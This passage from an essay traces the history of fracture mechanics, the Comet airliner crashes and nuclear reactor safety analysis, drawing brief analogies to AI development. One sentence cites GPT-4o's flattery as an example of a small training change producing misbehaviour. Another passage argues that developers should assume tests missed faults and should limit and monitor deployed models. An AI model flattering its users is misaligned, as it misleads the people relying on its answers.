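where σ is the stress far from the hole, *a* is half the length of the hole and ρ is the radius at its tip. If *a* is 10 mm and ρ is 0.1 mm, the stress at the tip is 20 times as high as elsewhere. For a perfectly sharp crack ρ is zero and the stress is infinite, so the slightest load should break any cracked object. Real cracked objects carry loads every day.

Griffith avoided this difficulty in 1920 by comparing two amounts of energy. When a crack lengthens, the stretched material around it relaxes and gives up energy, but making new surface uses energy. The longer the crack, the more energy each further millimetre gives up, while the cost per millimetre stays the same. Above a certain length the crack therefore runs by itself. Griffith put the breaking point at

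σ√a = √(2Eγ/π)

where E measures the stiffness of the material and γ is the energy needed for each unit of new surface. He tested this by putting cracked glass tubes and bulbs under pressure. Paris, in *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor*, reports an average of 239 for the left-hand side against a prediction of 133. He calls that an astounding result for a prediction from stiffness and surface energy alone, though he thinks Griffith also had some luck.

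For more than twenty years most engineers thought the argument applied only to glass and similar materials. Metal stretches and flows around a crack, which uses far more energy than creating the new surface does. Interest revived in the late 1940s, after many American tankers and cargo ships cracked during the Second World War. The physicist Egon Orowan estimated that in ship steel this flow took over 1,000 times as much energy as creating the surface. He and George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory kept Griffith's energy balance but included the energy used by the flowing metal.

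Irwin then found a quantity that was easier to use. Close to the tip of any crack in elastic material, the stresses form the same pattern, and only their intensity changes with the load and the size of the crack. For a crack of length 2*a* in a wide plate, this *stress-intensity factor* is

K = σ√(πa)

If one crack is four times as long as another but under half the stress, both have the same K, so the metal at their tips is under the same conditions. When K reaches a critical value, which a laboratory can measure for each material, the crack spreads rapidly. The mathematician Ian Sneddon had published the same stress pattern for a disc-shaped crack in 1946, but did not see what it meant for fracture. Irwin's equations were in circulation by 1957.

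Engineers can apply a result from a small laboratory strip to a structure as large and differently shaped as a ship or a wing, provided that K and the material are the same. AI developers have no similar measured quantity with which to settle the disagreement between Marks and Yudkowsky over how much carries over from weak models to strong ones.

### Paris's law and its reviewers

In June 1955 Boeing hired Paul Paris for the summer, just after he had finished a master's degree in mechanics. The company wanted to be sure its 707 airliner would not fail as the Comet had. Paris later admitted that he had known nothing about fracture and had been afraid to say so. He read about 120 papers in his first weeks, and only Irwin's made sense to him.

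A colleague asked whether the energy balance could explain how fatigue cracks grow, and Paris thought not. He changed his mind in 1957, when he first saw Irwin's equations for the crack tip. If K describes the conditions at the tip, then the rise and fall of K in each cycle ought to determine how far the crack advances. In its modern form the idea takes two formulas:

ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ

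Here Δσ is the range of stress in each cycle, and Y corrects for the shape of the part and equals 1 for a crack through a wide plate. The left side of the second formula is the growth of the crack per cycle, and C and *m* are constants that engineers measure for each material.

By 1959 Paris and his colleagues had data on two aluminium alloys from three independent laboratories. The specimens differed greatly in size, the loads varied fivefold and the test speeds fortyfold, yet for each alloy the growth rates fell close to a single curve. Three leading journals rejected their paper. According to Paris, the reviewers all objected that metal at the tip of a fatigue crack deforms permanently, so no quantity from elastic theory could predict the crack's growth. The metal does deform permanently, but usually only in a small region, and the elastic stresses around that region govern what happens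 inside it, so an elastic quantity can still predict growth.

UW Engineering's *Paris's Law celebrates 60 years* (2021) reports that the paper finally appeared in January 1961 in *The Trend in Engineering*, a magazine of the University of Washington's engineering college. Paris expanded the work into a doctoral thesis, *The Growth of Cracks Due to Variations in Load* (1962).

Suo points out that A. G. Thomas had found a similar law for rubber in 1958, before Paris. Thomas found that cracks grow in proportion to the square of the energy released. That energy varies with the square of K, so crack growth varies with the fourth power of K. Paris proposed the same exponent, *m* = 4, for metals.

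### From the law to an inspection date

Take *m* = 3 and C = 6.9 × 10⁻¹², values typical of ordinary structural steel when K is in MPa√m and growth in metres per cycle. The stress range is 100 MPa, Y is 1, and the part fails when *a* has grown from 1 mm to 25 mm. Adding up the growth over all the cycles gives a life of

N = 2(1/√a₁ − 1/√a₂) / C(YΔσ√π)³

with *a* in metres, or about 1.3 million cycles. For scale, a railway wheel one metre across turns that many times in roughly 4,100 km.

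At first the crack advances by about 1.2 nanometres per cycle, a few times the distance between atoms in iron. By the end it grows 125 times as fast. Half of the part's life is over before *a* reaches 2.8 mm. This helps explain why a part can pass inspections for years and then break soon after the last one.

Doubling the stress range would cut the life to an eighth if the part still broke at the same crack size. In practice, a smaller crack is enough to break it at the higher stress. If K at failure stays the same, the part breaks when *a* is about 6 mm, and less than a tenth of the original life remains. Starting from a crack of 0.5 mm instead of 1 mm increases the life by only about half. A designer who can choose between slightly cleaner metal and lower stress should usually choose lower stress.

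Suppose inspectors can reliably find cracks once *a* reaches 5 mm. Such a crack needs about 407,000 more cycles to reach 25 mm. If they inspect every 200,000 cycles, a crack they only just miss will have grown to about 9.5 mm by the next inspection, when they get another chance to find it. In the rule d + g < c, *d* is then 5 mm, *c* is 25 mm and *g* is about 4.5 mm, a figure the boilermakers of 1905 could not have worked out.

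The US Air Force made this kind of calculation compulsory after another crash. On 22 December 1969 an F-111 bomber lost its left wing after only 107 hours of flight, under less than half its design load. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) describes how a steel fitting in the wing had left the factory with a flaw 23.4 mm long and 5.9 mm deep, which every inspection had missed. The flaw grew only slightly before the steel broke. The Air Force had previously tested new structures for several lifetimes and assumed that the aircraft in service were equally sound.

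The US Air Force kept the F-111 flying by putting each complete aircraft under heavy load at −40°C. A large crack would break the structure on the ground, so an aircraft that survived could contain only smaller cracks, and engineers calculated how long the largest of these would take to become dangerous. A water test on a boiler had shown only that the plate would hold that day. With a crack-growth law, engineers could also use this kind of test to help decide when the next one was due.

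A 1974 specification extended the principle to new aircraft. Designers had to assume that every critical part already contained a crack. The crack had to stay below a dangerous size for two inspection periods if inspectors could reach the part, or for two design lifetimes if they could not. Schütz reports that older Air Force aircraft then had one fatal fatigue accident in 14 million flying hours. The F-111 crash and the date of the specification rule out UW Engineering's dating of the official requirement to the 1960s.

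### Where the law fails

The law describes only the middle stage of a crack's growth. Below a threshold of ΔK a crack hardly grows, and near the critical K it grows much faster than the formula predicts. Paris thought the exponent was 4 for all metals, but later experiments gave values from 2 to 20. At an exponent of 20, doubling the stress would shorten the fatigue life by a factor of about a million. Nobody has derived the law from the behaviour of atoms, so engineers must measure C and *m* for each material and should be wary of extrapolating beyond the range they tested.

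Very short cracks behave erratically because a single grain, a scratch or the fit of a bolt can affect them. Wanhill and colleagues cite a study of seams in pressurised cabins in which regular crack growth didn't begin until as much as 75% of the total life had passed. On high-performance military aircraft, cracks have started growing almost immediately from flaws smaller than 0.1 mm. Even a correct formula can therefore give a badly wrong result if the calculation assumes that growth starts at the wrong time.

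Loads in service also vary, whereas many laboratory tests repeat the same load. In 1968 Wolf Elber found that after a heavy load a crack closes before the next load has fallen to zero, so only part of the load cycle acts on the crack tip and the crack grows more slowly. Growth therefore depends on the order of the loads as well as their size. Schütz wrote in 1996 that nobody had conclusively solved the problem of predicting crack growth under varying loads.

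Corrosion can make the calculation even less accurate. One titanium alloy was a candidate for submarines and an American supersonic airliner until researchers tested it in salt water, where fatigue cracks grew up to 1,000 times as fast as in inert surroundings. An engineer with accurate measurements from dry air would have set an inspection interval hundreds of times too long. In AI terms, the change from dry air to salt water is a distribution shift, and nobody could have predicted the size of its effect from the dry-air results.

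The law works well within its range. In *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, Withey (2019) applied it to the first Comet lost in 1954 and calculated a life of 1,272 flights, close to the actual 1,290. However, he took the constants from tests on other Comets and already knew the actual figure.

### What came from accidents and what from the laboratory

| Year | Step | Years since the previous step | What prompted it | How people found the answer |
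|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | Rankine describes a creeping fissure | – | Broken axles | Reading the broken surfaces |
| 1870 | Wöhler's laws | 27 | Broken axles | Measured loads and test machines |
| 1903 | Cracks seen starting under the microscope | 33 | Laboratory research | Microscopy |
| 1920 | Griffith's energy balance | 17 | Weakness under repeated loads | Theory and glass tubes |
| 1957 | Irwin's stress-intensity factor | 37 | Cracked ships | Theory |
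| 1961 | Paris's growth law | 4 | Airliner crashes | Theory and other people's test data |
| 1974 | Air Force rule on assumed cracks | 13 | The F-111 crash | The growth law and a large test programme |

The crack-growth law came 119 years after the Versailles accident, and a binding rule based on it followed 13 years later. Failures in service prompted most of the steps along the way. Smith and Hillmansen (2004), in *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles*, say that research after the early accidents produced a phenomenological understanding, which described how axles behave without fully explaining why. Much of the later progress came from research for the aircraft industry.

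Rankine's work is the main exception to the claim that accidents show only that an explanation is missing. Within a year of the disaster, he worked out the essentials of the mechanism from five broken axles. But he could not prove it with a hammer, and most engineers went on believing a different explanation for sixty years. It took controlled experiments to persuade them, and a theory to calculate how long a cracked part would last.

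The role of experiments is fairly encouraging for Christiano's view. But the longest gap in the table, the 37 years between Griffith and Irwin, had more to do with engineers' beliefs than with slow testing machines. Griffith's idea was correct and already published, but engineers thought it did not apply to metal.

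## The Comet crashes: what testing had missed and what the inquiry changed

When de Havilland began to design the Comet in September 1946, engineers had been studying metal fatigue for about a century. The company tested the plane more rigorously than any regulator required. On 2 May 1952 the Comet became the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service. Within two years, one Comet had burst in mid-air from fatigue, and a second may have done the same. This raises a difficulty for anyone who, like Joshua Achiam, expects AI to become safe by adopting other engineers' practices, because de Havilland followed what most experts then considered good practice.

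### Twice the working pressure

To make jets profitable, de Havilland had to fly them above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners flew. Passengers at that height need a pressurised cabin. The Comet's cabin held air at up to 8.25 psi above the outside pressure, about 50% more than usual. Each flight pressurised and depressurised the cabin once, so it counted as one fatigue cycle.

British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure (P) without permanent stretching and 2P without breaking, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested two sections of the cabin to 2P. The company believed that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would never fail from fatigue at P, and the Air Registration Board, which vetted British airliners, agreed.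 Engineers did worry about fatigue in wings, because gusts had already broken some unexpectedly early, but the load on a cabin changes far less often.

By the middle of 1952 some of them had begun to worry about cabins too. In June 1953 the Board proposed a test of 15,000 cycles at 1¼P, with the extra quarter to allow for differences between cabins built to the same drawings. De Havilland went back to its 26-foot front test section and applied P about 16,000 times, which brought the total, with earlier tests, to 18,000 cycles. In September the skin failed from fatigue at the corner of a window, where there was a small defect. No Comet in service had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the company was planning for 10,000, so it took the result as proof of an ample margin.

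In hindsight, the margin was thin even if the test result is taken at face value. The inquiry's experts later estimated that the lives of nominally identical structures can vary by a factor of at least 9 when the stress is high. If de Havilland happened to test the strongest cabin of its kind, the weakest would have failed after 2,000 flights. The company had also tested at P instead of the proposed 1¼P. Withey later calculated that cracks in this alloy grow roughly with the fifth power of the stress, so they grow three times as fast at 1¼P. By that measure, 18,000 cycles at P were equivalent to only about 6,000 of the cycles the Board had in mind.

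### Two crashes and the flights between them

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London. About twenty minutes later its crew were radioing another aircraft when the message stopped mid-sentence. The Comet had broken up at about 27,000 feet. It fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people on board. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and two months earlier it had passed a routine pressure test at 11 psi, one and a third times its normal working pressure.

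The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation, stopped its Comet services at once. A committee drawn from the airline, the maker and the Board considered possible causes, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, wing fatigue, weak window panels and fire. It thought fire the most likely and had steel plate fitted around the turbines to catch broken blades, although no blade in an engine of this type had ever broken. Nobody on the committee had reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin, and de Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 test cycles had removed any doubt about it. The test had given false confidence before the crash, and afterwards it also led people away from the cause.

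Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Board, wrote that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". A separate safety board admitted that nobody had found the cause but saw no reason to restrict the aircraft. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March, while most of G-ALYP's cabin still lay on the seabed. On 8 April another Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples in the same part of its climb, killing 21 people. G-ALYY had made 900 flights and had also passed the test at 11 psi less than two months before.

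The court of inquiry blamed nobody for the return to service, because no country grounded every aircraft of a type after one unexplained accident. The court described the custom accurately, but it was a bad one for an aircraft with such a short record. The investigators turned to the cabin mainly because the second crash resembled the first, and also because the modifications seemed to rule out many other causes. They might have found the problem without the second crash, since they could have tested a whole cabin in January.

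### The cabin in the tank

On 18 April Arnold Hall decided to test a Comet cabin under repeated changes in pressure. Hall directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, where Griffith had worked on cracks a generation earlier. Engineers put the cabin of a third Comet, G-ALYU, into a tank and filled both with water, so that the weight of the water inside would not strain the skin. They then repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure and let it out again, while hydraulic rams bent the wings as gusts would. Each two-hour flight took five minutes to simulate. They used water because a cabin filled with compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb, probably destroying the evidence of where the break began.

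G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights before it went into the tank. After the equivalent of another 1,830, for a total of 3,060, the cabin split open from the corner of an opening in its side. Algae in the water had discoloured part of the break, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before the cabin split. Tarnish had shown the age of the crack at Cockenzie in much the same way. Percy Walker, who headed the Establishment's structures department, thought the test total of 3,060 might equal about 2,500 flights in service, because the tank did not reproduce engine vibration or the loads of take-off and landing.

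Meanwhile the Royal Navy was searching the seabed off Elba with grabs and television cameras. By the end of August, the Navy and local fishing boats had recovered about 70% of G-ALYP. One of the fishing boats brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole. Pieces of the cabin had also left paint and scratches across both wings, in a pattern that made sense only if the wings were still whole when the cabin burst.

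Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, still had doubts. If a Comet typically lasted 3,000 flights, he thought it improbable that two would fail after about 1,000. Walker replied that 900, 1,290 and 3,060 differed by a factor of little more than 3, which was narrow for structures under high stress. Tye could suggest no other cause, and the court accepted fatigue for G-ALYP. G-ALYY lay too deep to recover, and the court said only that the same cause was "at least possible". Wanhill and colleagues count both crashes as fatigue failures, which is more than the evidence showed.

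### Why 18,000 cycles had proved so little

The hoop stress formula for boilers, σ = pr/t, also applies to an airliner's cabin. With a pressure of 0.057 MPa (8.25 psi), a radius of 1,560 mm and the 0.91 mm skin that de Havilland used around the windows, the general stress is about 97 MPa. The alloy broke at about 450 MPa, so the cabin seems to have had a large safety margin.

Skin cannot carry stress across a hole, so the load goes around it and concentrates at the corners. De Havilland had calculated an average of 193 MPa over the two or three inches of skin nearest a corner. It made no closer estimate because it trusted tests more than calculations. Strain gauges that the Establishment attached to G-ALYU indicated a peak of about 297 MPa at the edge. Inglis's rough formula of 1913 gives almost the same answer. For an opening 19 inches wide with corners of 4-inch radius, the size of the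 one that failed in the tank, it multiplies the general stress by 2√(9.5/4), or about 3.1, which gives 300 MPa. The match is this close partly by luck, since the opening was not an ellipse and had a reinforcing frame. Still, a designer could have calculated that the corners were at risk.

De Havilland objected that a peak stress of 297 MPa at P implied 594 MPa at 2P, far more than the alloy could bear, yet the company's test section had survived 2P. It survived because the metal at the corners had stretched permanently instead of taking the extra load, which also accounts for much of the section's long life. A simplified calculation shows how. It assumes that the alloy stretches freely once the stress reaches 309 MPa, the lowest value its specification allowed according to *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows in a Comet I Fuselage* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962).

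| | Section tested to 2P | Cabin tested to 1⅓P |
|---|---|---|
| Stress at the corner if the metal did not yield | 594 MPa | 396 MPa |
| Actual stress at that pressure | 309 MPa | 309 MPa |
| Stress after the pressure comes off | −285 MPa | −87 MPa |
| Stress on later flights at P | 12 MPa | 210 MPa |

The negative figures mean that, after the overload, the surrounding skin squeezes each stretched corner. On later flights, cabin pressure has to overcome this squeeze before it can pull the corner open. Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the actual contrast would be smaller. The range of stress in each cycle is the same in both columns, but Wöhler had found that a given range does more damage when the maximum stress is high. De Havilland's strength test had therefore protected the same corners whose endurance the company later tried to measure, whereas G-ALYU had never been pressurised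 above 1⅓P.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the misleading result largely to this effect, but the inquiry's experts called it only a partial explanation. De Havilland had closed the open end of its test section with a stiff bulkhead near the critical windows. This changed the stress around the windows by an unknown amount. The later work by Atkinson and colleagues suggests another reason. They tested a fourth Comet, G-ALYR, under pressure alone, without bending its wings. Its first failure came after about twice as many cycles as G-ALYU's, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast.

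Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known that the earlier loading might lengthen the section's life, but had thought 18,000 cycles was enough to allow for that. He did not know how large this overload effect was, and he could not learn it from a test that ended in a pass. Byrnes's former colleagues would have wanted a prediction of the stress at each corner and a gauge to check it against. The court recommended much the same thing for future cabins.

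De Havilland tested a cabin section that had a different history from the cabins that carried passengers. An AI developer takes a similar risk by testing one version of a model and releasing another after further training. GPT-4o's flattery suggests that a few small changes can have a large effect.

### The square windows

Neither of the two known Comet failures began at a passenger window, although the popular story blames the crashes on square ones. The windows were rectangles, 16.6 inches by 14, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches. The failure in the tank began at the forward escape hatch on the left side. The text of the inquiry's report calls this a cabin window, but the captions to its photographs correctly call it a hatch. The failure in G-ALYP began at the rear one of the two roof openings that held the aerials of a radio direction finder.

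On G-ALYR, Atkinson and colleagues found cracks at sixteen corners, and every one began at a rivet hole rather than at the edge of the opening. Workers had countersunk these holes, widening them at the surface so that the rivet heads would lie flush, which left a thin, sharp rim of metal. The general stress there was perhaps half that at the edge of the opening, but the hole itself could have tripled it. The rivets held the frame that reinforced the opening, so the reinforcement had added a stress concentration. The next model, the Comet 2, had rounder windows, but in fatigue tests its cracks still began at rivet holes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*.

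There is still some truth in the popular story. De Havilland's own test section had failed at a window. On G-ALYR, nine windows cracked, the first after 5,248 cycles, and stress was higher at the window corners than at the hatch corners. But G-ALYR's roof openings showed no fatigue cracks in 11,319 cycles, so high stress at the corners can't fully explain why G-ALYP failed at a roof opening after 1,290 cycles.

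Withey blames a manufacturing defect. He concluded from a replica of the broken surface that there was a flaw about 1.5 mm long at the rim of the bolt hole, about 90 mm from the opening. A crack grew from it in both directions under a reinforcing plate, where inspectors could not see it. When the forward end reached the opening, the crack was suddenly long enough to spread rapidly.

His calculated life of 1,272 flights depends heavily on the 1.5 mm flaw length. If the flaw were 1 mm long, his formula would give about 2,300 flights. In *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I* (1997), he estimated the original flaw at about 0.1 mm, which would give about 74,000 flights in the later formula. He may have assumed different stresses then. Either way, the photographs of the hole support his account more strongly than the calculation's agreement with the actual 1,290 flights does.

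The court did not try to settle which small flaw started the cracking. A. J. Murphy, a metallurgist who gave evidence, thought it hardly mattered, because with the stress so high almost any flaw could have started a crack. He thought designers should lower the general stress so that they could tolerate the ordinary imperfections of a factory. If the rate of crack growth is proportional to the fifth power of stress, halving the stress slows a crack 32 times, a greater improvement than any inspector could have made to the rivet holes.

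### From safe life to damage tolerance

De Havilland took Murphy's advice and planned thicker skin and redesigned openings. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes how the company also shared what it had learned with the rest of the industry. From July 1956, British rules required a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. A much-altered Comet 4 entered service in October 1958.

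The larger change was in what engineers tried to guarantee. The Comet was a *safe-life* design: its makers worked out how long the structure would last without serious cracks and planned to repair or replace parts before then. This becomes impractical when some structures last nine times as long as others. If G-ALYU was at the top of that range, the weakest Comet would have lasted 340 flights, and an airline that wanted to be sure would have had to retire every Comet by then.

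From the late 1950s, makers of airliners turned to *fail-safe* design. They still aimed for a long life without cracks, but they also built the structure to hold together after losing one member, or with an easily visible crack, until somebody noticed the damage. An engineer named Swift later examined the Comet by this standard, and Wanhill and colleagues summarise his results. The cabin could have survived a crack spanning one or even two of the spaces between its frames if the crack ran midway between the slots cut in the frames. It could not have survived such a crack along the line of the slots, because de Havilland had fitted no straps there to stop it. How the skin joined the frames also mattered. In the tank tests on G-ALYR, cracks went straight past frames that were only bolted on, but where rivets joined the skin to a frame, one crack stopped at a rivet hole for more than 1,800 cycles.

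The US Air Force was slow to apply the lesson. It had accepted the Boeing B-47 bomber on the basis of a static test in 1950, and kept buying it until 1957, two years after the Comet inquiry reported. In March and April 1958 it lost four B-47s to fatigue. It set up a programme that included fatigue tests only after these losses, and the programme still did not require fail-safe design. Lincoln (2000), in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*, says that structural failures have been the main cause of changes in design rules, and that civil accidents have influenced military specifications and vice versa. The Comet crashes, however, were evidently not enough to make the Air Force set up such a programme for the B-47.

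Fail-safe design works only if inspectors see the damage in time. On G-ALYR, a crack was about 90% of the way through its life by the time it was 6 mm long, and Atkinson and colleagues found cracks that small only because they had stripped the paint and knew where to look. Under *damage tolerance*, the principle behind the Air Force's rule after the F-111 crash, engineers instead assume a crack exists, calculate how fast it would grow, and set inspection dates accordingly.

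The same reasoning shows why the routine tests at 11 psi had given so little assurance. On Withey's figures, G-ALYP's crack was about 6 mm long when the aircraft passed its test in November 1953. The test would have burst the cabin only if the crack had been longer than about 93 mm, and a crack of that length would have grown to 165 mm, where the cabin gave way, in just one or two more flights. A pass therefore guaranteed the next flight but hardly any after it. Nobody could have made this calculation in 1953, because Paris's law did not yet exist.

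Designers of fail-safe structures also assumed that damage would take the form of one large, visible crack. In the Aloha Airlines accident of 1988, many small cracks joined up. Wanhill and colleagues say the accident drew attention to widespread cracking and corrosion in ageing aircraft.

AI developers can apply part of damage tolerance without waiting for a theory of how models fail. They can assume that their tests missed a fault in a model, limit what the model can do, and monitor it in use. Deciding how often to inspect it is harder, because they cannot yet calculate how fast a hidden fault would become dangerous.

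## Nuclear power: can failure mechanisms be found before the accident?

In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a nuclear power plant could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Railways had learned about axles by waiting for them to break, but no government would accept learning about reactors that way. Engineers had to work out how a reactor would fail before one did. Byrnes asks much the same of anyone who builds a superintelligent system, so the history of nuclear power is a fair test of how well people can find failure mechanisms before an accident.

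### Accidents on paper

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying. In a large plant of the 1970s, this heat might be 3% of 3,000 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly 40 kilograms of water a second. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, which engineers call a *loss-of-coolant accident*, pumps must replace the water before the fuel melts.

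The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, listed the accidents that a plant had to survive. For each of these *design-basis accidents*, the builder made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and showed that the plant would cope. The best known was the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. Builders also had to provide several separate barriers, the last being a strong containment building. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) explains that this approach did not use probabilities. The AEC thought a major accident extremely unlikely but admitted that nobody would ever know exactly how unlikely.

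A containment building can hold in radioactivity regardless of what caused the leak. But in 1966 experts realised that reactors were now so large that a molten core might get through the steel vessel and then the containment. The AEC could no longer argue that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant, so it had to argue that a meltdown was very unlikely. It moved its research from molten cores to the emergency cooling that was supposed to prevent them.

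### Breaking a reactor on purpose

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho drained a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. In several tests the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The AEC held public hearings and set stricter limits on how hot the fuel could become. Engineers also built a real reactor, with about a sixtieth of the power of a commercial one, to put it through such accidents. In December 1978 they simulated a large pipe break for the first time with the reactor running, and the fuel stayed cooler than they had predicted.

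They could do this because water, steam and steel behave much the same in small and large reactors, although scaling up the results took care. But they had to choose which failure to test, and they had started with large breaks. Less than four months later, a small leak destroyed a reactor in Pennsylvania.

Engineers have also used experiments to track how neutrons from the core gradually make the vessel's steel brittle. This lowers the stress intensity K at which a crack runs. Since K grows with the square root of crack length, halving the critical K cuts the length of a dangerous crack to a quarter. In the rule d + g < c, *c* shrinks while the inspectors' *d* stays the same.

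Operators therefore hang samples of the vessel's steel inside the reactor, take some out every few years and break them with a pendulum. Many samples sit closer to the core than the vessel wall does, so they age faster. If a sample absorbs neutrons at twice the wall's rate, it should be about as brittle after ten years as the wall will be after twenty. As with any accelerated test, the faster dose may not do quite the same damage as the slower one. In 1991 the owners of Yankee Rowe, a plant in Massachusetts with little sample data, could not resolve doubts about how brittle its vessel had become. They shut the plant and never restarted it.

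### Counting the ways to fail

Analysts used two kinds of diagram to look for accidents that were not on the AEC's list. An *event tree* starts with a mishap and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

Suppose a plant has a small leak once in 100 years, and either of two pumps can replace the water. Each pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so the plant should lose its cooling once in a million years.

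Now suppose that a share β of each pump's failures comes from something that disables every pump, such as a fire in shared cables. With *p* as the chance that one pump fails, the chance that both do is

P = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If β is one tenth, P is about 0.00108, almost eleven times as high as before. A third pump hardly helps:

| | Two pumps | Three pumps |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
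| One failure in ten disables every pump | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |

Operators can increase the risk further. If a misleading gauge leads them to switch off the pumps in one leak out of ten, the plant will lose its cooling about once in 1,000 years, however many pumps it has. A hundred such plants would together have about one accident every ten years.

In 1969 analysts disagreed enormously about how likely a reactor was to fail to shut itself down after a routine disturbance. General Electric put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff put the failure rate of shutdown systems at about one in 1,000. The consultant E. P. Epler had reached a similar figure by counting causes that could disable several components at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. In February 1983 both automatic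 shutdown breakers failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey, twice in four days, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. A company other than General Electric had made the Salem reactor, but the failures showed how little can be proved by multiplying small probabilities together.

In March 1975, a fire disabled shared equipment at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks ignited the foam around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled all the emergency core cooling on one reactor. Operators used pumps meant for other purposes to keep the core covered with water. Epler had identified this danger six years earlier, and workers had put out a similar small fire two days before the accident.

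The first full study of this sort, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), appeared that October. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led it. The AEC had begun the study, and its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it. For one type of reactor, Rasmussen's team started with about 130,000 possible sequences of events. They removed those that made no physical sense, such as an electric pump working after the power has failed, which left about 650. They then dropped those too improbable to affect the total, which left 78.

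Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, while the AEC had expected one in a million. The main contributors were small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, rather than the large pipe break that regulators had focused on. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Rasmussen's figure implies about one meltdown in that time, and the AEC's implies 0.02. The comparison is rough because he studied only American designs, but his method clearly gave a closer estimate than the AEC's intuition.

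Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove they had found every important accident sequence. They were less cautious in their summary, which compared the risk from reactors with the risk from meteorites. A review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations indefensible. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a later NRC history, this seemed to be the end of the method until the accident at Three Mile Island revived it two months later.

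### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open on the pressuriser, a tank in the reactor system at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the reactor had. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the tank, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the operators cut back the emergency pumps, as they had been trained to do. The reactor was at only 9% of full power, the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and no serious harm followed.

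Several people understood what this meant. In November, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had made the reactor, suggested that the company warn its customers. Devanney recounts in *A Little Background* that a colleague in the training department replied sarcastically that the operators had been right, since everything had turned out well. In February 1978 the company's head of emergency cooling wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, core damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". An NRC official and an engineer at another utility had also spotted the problem. None of this reached the operators of other plants.

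On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company. A control room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators assumed it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off. The operators saw the water level rising and cut the flow from the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the core would have survived if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve open.

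The commission also concluded that, on Rasmussen's figures, people should have expected such an accident in the 400 reactor-years that American plants had run by then. The commission presumably meant the leak more than the melting, because at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was only about 2%. Rasmussen's study had correctly identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important, but the NRC had made little systematic use of it, and few people had checked what an operator would see during a small leak.

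The accident also revealed things that neither the study nor Davis-Besse had. The utility and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not build up significantly in the containment for weeks, even after a large break. Within ten hours at Three Mile Island, steam reacting with the metal around the fuel had produced enough hydrogen to burn or explode. Investigators had unusually good data because Babcock & Wilcox had installed a recorder for the plant's start-up and forgotten to remove it. Even so, the commission warned that nobody was likely to know the full damage until the core could be recovered and examined. In 1985, engineers got a camera to the bottom of the vessel and found roughly 20 tonnes of core material.

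Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, and the President's Commission expected the release to have a negligible effect on people's physical health. The containment held in an accident its designers had not planned for.

### Learning from smaller events

Within a year the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants, rates them confidentially and passes lessons from one plant to another. The utilities had a strong reason to watch each other, since one company's accident could close all the companies' reactors.

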